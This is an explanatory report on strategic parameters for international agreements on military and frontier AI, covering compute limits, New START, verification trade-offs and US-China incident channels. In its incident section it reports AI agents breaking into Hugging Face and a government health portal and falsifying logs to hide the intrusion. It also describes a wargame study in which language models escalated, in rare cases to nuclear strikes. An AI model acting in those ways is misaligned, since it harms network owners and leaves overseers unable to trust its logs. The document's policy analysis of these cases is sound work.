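# Strategic Parameters for Designing International Agreements on Military and Frontier AI

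## Military AI, frontier AI and the parts of an international agreement

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a bargain in which states accept limits on the AI systems they build or use because other states accept them too. The closest precedent is arms control, diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons to make war less likely. Governments have practised arms control for decades with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but they have barely begun with AI. As of December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue and an agreed channel for AI incidents, but no treaty between them limits AI.

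### Two overlapping targets

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that there is no universally agreed definition of AI. Military AI is easier to define, because the definition can be based on who owns the system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take it to cover the systems that a nation's armed forces develop, operate or use. This includes much more than weapons. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's institute for disarmament research, lists command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and simulation among the tasks that AI serves, and Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, also includes tools that help commanders make decisions. A program that sorts intelligence reports is therefore military AI, as is a drone that picks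 its own target. However, UNIDIR notes that some states include humanitarian relief after natural disasters in the military domain, while others include only the battlefield, so a treaty on "military AI" that left the term undefined would bind its members unequally.

Frontier AI, by contrast, is defined by ability. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day across many tasks. This definition is awkward for a treaty because a model at the frontier this year will soon be ordinary.

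Military AI and frontier AI overlap. Suppose a bank uses a general model to write and repair its software. To do this well, the model must be able to read a large program, find mistakes in it and write code to fix them. An intruder needs the same skills. Given the program that controls a power station, the same model, unchanged, could find a flaw, plan how to exploit it and write the code for each step. Specialists call technology with both civilian and military applications "dual use".

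In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on sensitive exports, added "intrusion software" to its dual-use list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this as the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. The precedent is only partial, because intrusion software is designed for a particular purpose, while a general model's purpose depends on how people use it.

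Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect frontier models to be added to existing military tools. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4, play the military or foreign-policy leaders of nations in a simulated world. The models' options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models showed rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. These models are now old, though a 2025 study of twelve newer ones had similar results, and a simulation differs from real military decision-making. The set-up matters here because the researchers could give a commercial model a commander's role with a written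 prompt and did not need a military model.

Military AI and frontier AI therefore overlap, but neither includes all of the other. An agreement limited to military AI would not cover civilian models that an army could quickly take over. An agreement limited to frontier AI would restrict hospitals and software firms as well as armies, but would not cover the small, specialised programs that steer drones.

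### Compute, training and inference

Frontier AI has a large physical footprint, so arms control may be possible even though software is easy to copy and hide. A modern model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers process large amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which specialised AI chips perform in data centres. This computing power is called compute.

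The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer running 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with only 1,000 such chips could reach the same total in 1,000 days. A limit on chips therefore slows a determined developer down, while a limit on total FLOP caps the run however long it takes.

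Generating one answer through inference takes far less compute than training a model, but a popular model generates a great many answers. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so counting a state's chips does not reveal whether it is training a new model or running an existing one.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for basing verification on compute. First, frontier AI depends on it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Second, large clusters of chips are detectable. Third, suppliers can withhold chips, which is hardly possible with data or algorithms that anyone can copy. Fourth, compute is measurable. Fifth, production is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board is much less hopeful about inspecting the models themselves,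 because present techniques are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. Designers would therefore limit compute as a proxy for danger, which they cannot yet measure directly.

The stand-in works better for frontier AI than for weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The first conclusion is more persuasive because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, though it depends on developing and installing new verification equipment.

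### The parts of an agreement

New START, the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, shows what such an agreement has to contain. The two governments signed it in April 2010.

It begins with the things limited and the thresholds. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads, on a combined total of at most 700 land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. A third ceiling, of 800, covered missile launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. This ceiling was meant to hinder breakout, in which one side violates an agreement and succeeds in advancing before others can respond. A side with hundreds of spare launchers could have loaded them quickly.

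Numerical limits mean little without counting rules. Under New START, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure. A new land-based missile began to count when it first left the factory, and a new silo when its door was first installed and closed. A limit on AI chips would raise the same questions, including whether a chip counts when it leaves the factory or when someone switches it on, and whether a chip with half the speed counts as half a chip.

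The next step is declarations. The two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and notified each other of changes. In an AI agreement, declarations would divide the world's chips into those a state has reported (declared compute) and those it has not (undeclared compute).

Verification is how one party checks whether another is complying. Under New START, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide what it was meant to see. Each could also carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each carry a single warhead. The host could drape covers over them as long as the number stayed evident. The covers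 dealt with what the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state. For AI, the secrets would include the model weights and the methods behind them, and nobody has an equally simple way to protect those during an inspection.

Enforcement was the least developed part of the treaty, which set no penalty for a violation. It created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year, and left each side free to withdraw. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* reports that Russia suspended inspections in August 2022, the United States declared it non-compliant in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation that February, citing hostile Western actions. The United States responded in kind by withholding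 its own data and notifications. Even without inspections, the limits largely held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department later found no large-scale Russian activity above them, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. It based that judgement on national technical means alone. An AI agreement could not rely on such means to the same extent, because satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

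The remaining clauses deal with time. New START took effect in February 2011, after both states had ratified it, and gave them seven years to meet its limits. It was to last ten years, with one extension of up to five. Amendments had to go through the same procedure as the treaty, although either side could raise a new kind of weapon in the Commission. This timetable suited missiles. If training compute kept doubling every six months, however, it would grow about 16,000-fold over the same seven years, so an AI agreement would need a much quicker way to revise its numerical limits.

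An international agreement on frontier AI would also need a way to end or loosen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty should lapse. The treaties deal mainly with states that want to leave early. For a cap on training compute, Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. If a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them, the members need to be free of their obligations before it catches up. Finke therefore recommends that a departing state give four months' notice, compared with three in New START, because the fastest construction of a frontier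 data centre so far took around four months. If construction became faster, the notice period would need to be shorter.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports no negotiations on a successor in any format. Anyone who uses nuclear arms control as a model for AI agreements has to account for its current state.

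### Strategic parameters

Finke's notice period depends on a fact about the construction industry, and much else in an agreement depends on similar facts. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, calls them strategic parameters. His literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines them as "features of the world" that "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI governance challenge", and sorts them into technical, deployment and governance parameters. They determine which interventions are necessary or viable. Maas observes that people who favour different policies often hold different views of the parameters.

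For the designer of an agreement on military or frontier AI, seven matter most.

| Parameter | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|
| What is restricted | Which object or activity carries the danger and is definite enough to limit |
| Threshold | Where the limit should sit, and how closely the chosen measure follows the danger |
| Compute visibility | How well outsiders can tell where AI chips are and how many there are |
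| Verifiability of use | Whether other parties can check what declared chips are doing |
| Response window | How long a detected violation remains open to an effective answer |
| Participation | Which states must join for the limits to mean anything |
| Enforcement | What happens to a violator, and whether the threat is believable |

The first two are partly choices and partly features of the world. Negotiators can set any threshold they like, but they don't control whether it restrains anything dangerous.

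A single parameter can greatly affect what an agreement requires. Suppose two rival states agree to cap the size of training runs, and each owns chips at many sites, large and small. In this example, only the verifiability of use varies, depending on the chips' security features. Today's chips have few such features, and an outsider could not trust the data they provide about themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, therefore requires states to gather their AI chips at declared sites, where others can monitor them. It describes this as the only feasible option at present short of destroying existing stocks. Each state would have to move valuable equipment, some of it privately owned, and open the sites to foreign monitoring.

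The same draft accepts that chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms for remote governance by outsiders would no longer need to be moved. The cap and the parties would stay the same, but the treaty would then be about chip design, and a government that would never admit foreign inspectors might conceivably sign it. Experts disagree about how far off such chips are. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

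## How researchers identify the variables that matter

Some researchers identify strategic parameters by surveying the literature and sorting what they find. Others build mathematical models of bargaining, compare past treaties or question experts. Each method misses something, so a variable found through several methods deserves more trust than one that depends on a single set of assumptions.

### Mapping the problem

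Maas found his three types of parameter by reviewing research on AI governance. In *Advanced AI Governance*, the technical parameters include how fast AI will improve, whether warning signs will precede a sudden jump in ability, and how hard it is to make advanced systems behave as intended. The deployment parameters cover where the researchers and chips are, which firms control bottlenecks in the supply chain, and how much developers invest in safety. The governance parameters include public trust in those developers, the laws that already apply to them, and the capacity of states to enforce new ones. AI could itself alter the governance parameters, for example by changing how states monitor arms control.

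The division is useful because governments control some parameters better than others. They can train inspectors and pass laws. They can also use subsidies and export controls to influence where chips go, though slowly. They cannot decide how difficult it is to make an AI system safe, so an agreement has to work however difficult that turns out to be.

A literature review does not show which parameters matter most. Maas deliberately searched broadly and estimates that he captured at best about 70% of the relevant research. He also found the literature better organised on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. Researchers may have studied some parameters heavily only because those parameters were easy to measure.

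Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) asked a narrower question, which was when states are likely to cooperate on AI that could transform the world. He offered six conditions and judged how AI compares with other subjects of international agreement.

| Condition that favours cooperation | Dafoe's judgement of AI |
|---|---|
| The parties see a strong common interest in agreeing | Possibly favourable, if they come to fear that racing could end in human extinction |
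| They otherwise trust each other | Possibly favourable, since China and the West were cooperating more than rivals in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| Compliance is easy, public and quick to verify | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| A party runs little risk if the other side defects | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
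| The parties have little other incentive to defect | Unfavourable |

Dafoe called these conditions conjectures and did not test them against past negotiations. His judgement of relations between China and the West dates from August 2018, which makes it weak evidence in December 2026. The condition about risk remains more useful because he said what would satisfy it. Defection is less dangerous when a breakout takes a long time, when the technology favours defence, and when everyone can predict that the next generation of systems will not transform the balance of power.

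The list leaves out the number of states involved. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) includes it, noting that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can obtain a technology and one actor's defection tempts others to follow. No world authority enforces arms control, so states generally rely on reciprocity, with each complying because the others do, and this is easier for two states than for twenty.

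In his list, Dafoe also treats verification as simply good, and more public verification as better. Research on past arms control suggests that verification is the main difficulty.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of global GDP. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling, because rivals could negotiate the outcome that arming would bring and save the money. Each side may fear that the other will cheat in secret, but a state that wanted to prove its honesty could allow inspections, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

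Their model has two states. The arming state could build a new weapon. The monitoring state could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself, all at a cost. In each period, the monitoring state either takes one of these steps or offers a settlement. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and, if it accepts the offer, whether to work on the weapon anyway. The monitoring state always finds out if the work succeeds, but it may not detect a failed attempt.

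A deal holds only if cheating is a bad bet. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, the condition is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one period's secret work succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitoring state detects the work if it fails. Either event reveals the cheating, so the total chance of discovery is p + d(1 − p). S is the largest reward that the monitoring state can offer for compliance, which is what both sides save by avoiding conflict. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the work.

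Suppose that S is 20, G is 50, k is 0.5 and each period is a month. If a month's work has a 5% chance of success, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 50 − 0.5 = 2, and the deal holds if d is at least about 5%. If better technology doubles the monthly chance of success to 10%, the right-hand side rises to 4.5 and d must be at least about 14%, so the required level of monitoring nearly triples. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum value of d the transparency requirement.

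Inspectors raise d, but they may also learn how to attack a base or how weak the rest of the army is. The security requirement is the limit on openness beyond which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose that intelligence alone gives a 3% monthly chance of detection, and that the arming state can safely open up until the chance reaches 10%. A deal that needs a 5% chance is possible, but one that needs 14% is not, even though both states would benefit from it.

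In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could increase monitoring to match. Rapid progress in AI would then not rule out an agreement. This result assumes that periods are short, so that the monitoring state can react before much arming takes place. In the example, if a single month's work had a 50% chance of success, the right-hand side would be 24.5. Even certain detection would put only 20 at stake, so the arming state would cheat. The result would therefore not apply to an AI project that could leap ahead before anyone responded.

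Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three arms races, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to examine the office because it had concealed the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

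Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only intrusive inspections would have detected the switch. The Allies had carried out such inspections in defeated Germany and thought they worked, but Britain refused to accept them at home because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

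In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed intrusive inspections but protected the most sensitive sites. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. An equivalent device for AI would confirm a data centre's compliance without exposing the models inside it.

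The cases fit the theory well, but nobody can observe the severity of the trade-off directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer it from what officials said. Some officials changed their minds about it. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military secrets. This gives some support to other scholars, who regard domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off prevents inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Both accounts may be true. If so, an AI agreement needs inspections that are safe, and political leaders must be convinced of this even if the people who run the inspected sites object.

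### Telling military and civilian uses apart

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, states need more monitoring to catch a violation, which raises the minimum level of monitoring in the model above. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement, which lowers the model's maximum.

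They applied the two variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and tanks: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

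Changes over time are the most persuasive evidence, because they hold much else constant. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to destroy it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed, even though the two governments reached agreements on missiles in the same period.

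Researchers offer two explanations for why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to military missiles having moved into underground silos, so that they no longer looked like space launchers. If surveillance was decisive, governments seeking AI agreements should invest in ways of detecting hidden chips and secret training. If the visible difference between missiles and space launchers was decisive, they should try to make permitted and forbidden AI look different, perhaps by keeping them on different hardware or at different sites.

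*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same two variables, distinguishability and integration, and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it to military use. A general-purpose model has no distinctive physical form. The same training produces a civilian assistant and a military one, both can run in the same data centre, and conversion may take no more than a new written instruction. Integration is also high because a model has many uses and new ones are easy to add. Fujimoto and Benz likewise expect military AI to be harder to verify than biological weapons, because software develops quickly, its supply chains are complex, and the line between civilian and military uses is blurred.

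The placement changes when the agreement restricts something narrower than "AI". A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips in a data centre, and only a few organisations can afford one. Outsiders still can't tell what the chips are computing, so distinguishability is low, but there are far fewer sites and participants than in AI as a whole. This puts the largest training runs closer to nuclear technology, for which states have accepted intrusive inspections. If businesses and armies move more of their daily work onto the same clusters, inspectors will be able to see more unrelated secrets, and large-scale training could join satellites in the worst category.

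Applying these findings to AI is reasoning by analogy, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only improves other weapons. They add that most of the technologies they excluded are hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreement limits them. They do not count this as proof, since states had little to gain from limiting many of those technologies.

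States' potential gains also explain why *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It argues that racing to build it is self-defeating, and that an agreement to control its development could succeed even with an imperfect trade-off. In the worked example, if the gain from cheating, G, falls from 50 to 30 while a month's work still has a 10% chance of success, the required chance of detection falls from 14% to about 3%, which intelligence gathering alone could provide. However, leaders act on the gain they expect, so a government that believed it could control a superintelligence would still expect a large one.

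### Lessons from earlier agreements

In historical comparison, researchers study existing treaties to learn what made them work or fail. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. For each, it describes the purpose, powers, decision-making process and, most informatively, at least one case of suspected non-compliance.

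The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union was a party, yet from 1973 to 1991 its Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned the programme's scale from two scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

The IAEA has inspectors, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. UN sanctions and years of negotiation led to a deal in 2015. Iran accepted extensive monitoring and limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and Iran later reduced its compliance.

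Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The convention has some of the strongest inspection powers in arms control. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the inspected state cannot refuse it. Only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council can stop it. Syria's violations were detected, and the treaty's organisation suspended its rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the UN Security Council. The matter remained largely unresolved in 2024.

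The Wassenaar Arrangement makes every decision by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used its position to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods, and other members introduced their own export controls outside the arrangement.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and that agreements also need enforcement, a way to adapt to new technology, a balance of power among members and some benefit for those who join. The IAEA, for instance, helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully. However, formal inspections may do more to deter cheating and confirm suspicions than to discover secret programmes. In Iran and the Soviet Union, people with inside knowledge or connections revealed the violation before any inspector did, and much of Iraq's biological weapons programme came to light only after Saddam's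 son-in-law defected. An AI agreement would therefore have good reason to protect engineers who report violations.

The United States faced this trade-off in 2001, when it rejected a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons: American officials worried that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information, and their ambassador objected that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts". The proposed inspections were thus too intrusive for American companies and too weak to catch a determined violator, so in the model's terms the minimum was above the ceiling.

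The comparison's main weakness is that all five arrangements it covers came into existence, so it cannot show why other negotiations failed. A feature that all five share might also be common among failed proposals. The research on the trade-off avoids this problem by including failures such as the interwar talks on air forces and the anti-satellite negotiations. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of strong inspections from the effects of other factors, such as good relations between the parties.

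### How far the nuclear analogy holds for chips

These comparisons draw mainly on nuclear arms control, yet an AI agreement would probably restrict a commercial product. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds plausible similarities between verification in the two fields. Both involve restricting companies as well as governments, protecting sensitive information, countering well-resourced adversaries and tracking dual-use items across a whole country. The main difference it identifies is political, because states treated AI security as a fairly low priority in 2023 and so were probably less willing to accept burdensome verification. This could change as the risks become more pressing.

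The analogy is strongest for production. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Fissile material is made slowly in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning it into a weapon is quicker, takes less space and could happen at many military bases. Advanced chips also come from a few large, conspicuous factories, so outsiders have a reasonable chance of knowing how many chips exist. Using the chips is more like making the weapon, because an owner can change what they run within hours at any suitable data centre. A treaty that limited chip production would therefore face a milder trade-off than one that regulated chip use.

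Commercial ownership of data centres has both advantages and drawbacks for inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms with no security role operate the sites and a free press already reports on the country. A data centre that serves shops and banks fits this description better than a weapons laboratory does, but the security advantage would disappear if an army or intelligence service rented space in the same building. Inspecting a data centre could also expose the secrets of thousands of customers, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little beyond nuclear technology. Companies would also resist inspections for commercial reasons, as the chemical industry did when it pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

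Chips also differ from nuclear material. A civilian nuclear programme has to build a weapon before it becomes a military one, which gives inspectors something to look for, whereas a chip can train a forbidden model without being modified. Nuclear experience is therefore a better guide to counting chips than to judging how people use them.

### Race models, simulations and expert judgement

Some variables concern rivals that have not yet reached an agreement. Formal models of a technology race typically assume that each developer can move faster by being less careful. The central worry, as Dafoe describes it, is that when being first brings large gains, competitors will take less care than they would if they could act together.

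Dafoe finds it plausible, but questions whether it is robust, that a race is most dangerous when it is close, because a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and still stay ahead. He cites a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, an agreement that held back the leader while others caught up might increase the danger. Dafoe also leaves open how much openness about research affects a race, which matters for treaty design because each side would learn from declarations and inspections who was ahead. Researchers can use models to work out which assumptions produce which result, but they need other evidence to judge which assumptions describe Washington and Beijing.

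Researchers use expert surveys to estimate timing. Dafoe helped Katja Grace and colleagues survey AI researchers about when AI would be better than all humans at all tasks. The median respondent gave a probability of about 10% within ten years and about 25% within twenty. Dafoe warned against relying on these figures because the respondents were not forecasting specialists and nobody knew how accurate their probabilities were. The survey also predates today's large language models, and its figures are now of historical interest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's collected estimates for secure chips have a similar weakness. They differ widely and measure how much experts disagree, which is a reason for designers to prepare for both outcomes.

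Wargames have players act as decision-makers and record what they do. Rivera and colleagues ran a wargame with language models as the players, so researchers can repeat it many times under the same conditions. The experiment identified a variable that treaty models omit, namely how an AI system behaves once it has a role in military decisions. It provides no evidence about how human leaders would bargain over a treaty or respond to a suspected violation.

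The evidence for each variable is therefore uneven:

| Variable | Method that identified it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the transparency-security trade-off | Bargaining model and cases from three arms races | Strong for conventional and nuclear weapons, untested for AI |
| Gain from cheating and speed of success | The same bargaining model | Clear in theory, but nobody can yet measure either for AI |
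| Distinguishability and integration | Comparison of 24 weapon technologies | Good for weapons, by analogy only for AI |
| Powers of inspection and enforcement | Case studies of five agreements | Moderate, since the sample leaves out failed negotiations |
| Location of chips and control of supply | Literature mapping | Good evidence that it matters, none on how much |
| Common interest and trust between the parties | Dafoe's conjectures | Weak and quickly out of date |
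| Size of the leader's advantage | Formal models of races | Weak, since models disagree about its effect |
| Time until much more capable AI | Expert surveys | Weak |
| Tendency of AI systems to escalate | Simulated wargames | Moderate for the models tested, weak for real crises |

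## Agreements on military uses and on AI incidents

Some agreements would cover only the use of AI, not its development. Governments could promise to warn each other when an AI system escapes human control, to keep people in charge of certain military decisions, or to give up a class of weapon. Some of these promises need much more checking than others. A government that receives a warning can search its own networks for the escaped system, but to check a promise about another army's drones, it needs some way to find out what software they run.

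### Warning a rival about an incident

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept to "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An American official who refers to SI may therefore mean AI in general rather than AI far more capable than humans.

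Recent break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had made such a channel more urgent. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They then falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither victim was Chinese. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worried about what would happen if one were, because it is unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

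If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American laboratory and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, the laboratory would have to notice and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the American government might first hear of the break-in from the Chinese government. American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on, which would require an agreed threshold and, Triolo thinks, dedicated technical staff. Finally, someone in Beijing would have to receive the message, understand it and convince those deciding how to respond.

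In mid-November 2026, most of this was still undefined. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the real questions were what counted as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The experts VOA interviewed suggested triggers that would produce very different channels.

| Possible trigger | Suggested by | Would a break-in like the one at Hugging Face count if the victim were Chinese? |
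|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Triolo | Yes |
| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Only if the damage were serious |
| An AI system behaves unexpectedly, or an accident occurs, during research | Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Yes, and so might an accident that never left the laboratory |
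| Someone uses AI in a deliberate attack | Sisson | No, unless the intrusion turned out to be deliberate |

A low threshold would generate many notices, mostly about trivial intrusions, but under a high one the governments would not use the channel until a hospital had shut down, when the injured government might already be preparing to retaliate. Triolo's trigger seems better for preventing misunderstandings, because a network's owner will often find an intruder before working out its purpose. The two governments could limit the number of notices by listing the networks that matter most.

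The parties would also need to agree on what each side should do after an alert. Sisson proposes that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, reach both leaders quickly. The proposal covers who should be told, but not whether the recipient should hold back from retaliating or whether the sender should help shut down the AI agent.

The recipient must also believe the message. A state that attacked deliberately could use the same channel to call the attack an accident, so an honest sender would need to supply evidence. The obvious evidence is the laboratory's own logs, but the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs, and sharing genuine ones could show a rival how the system works. Inspections involve a larger version of this trade-off between proving a claim and protecting secrets. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well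 the two sides protect sensitive information.

Even an honest government with good logs may be unable to explain an AI accident. Fujimoto and Benz cite a discussion in which Chris Meserole, an AI policy specialist, argued that calming a crisis would be exceedingly difficult once one state mistook another's AI accident for aggression. Governments normally settle such misunderstandings by discussing the evidence until they agree on an explanation. AI systems can fail in ways nobody can explain simply or promise to prevent, so Fujimoto and Benz want states to establish communication protocols suited to AI before they deploy autonomous weapons.

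Governments often have their own reasons to use the channel, which is its main advantage. If an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese network and Beijing is likely to find it, Washington gains by explaining first. The incentive is much weaker for an accident that stays inside a laboratory, since a report would reveal a weakness to a rival that would probably never have learned of the accident otherwise. The channel is therefore more likely to work for cross-border intrusions than for Sisson's research accidents, even though research accidents could give the earliest warning of a dangerous system.

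Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, in an hour-long meeting during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that also had trade and energy on its agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the AI dialogue, or whether anyone settled how the channel would work. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

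### Keeping humans in control

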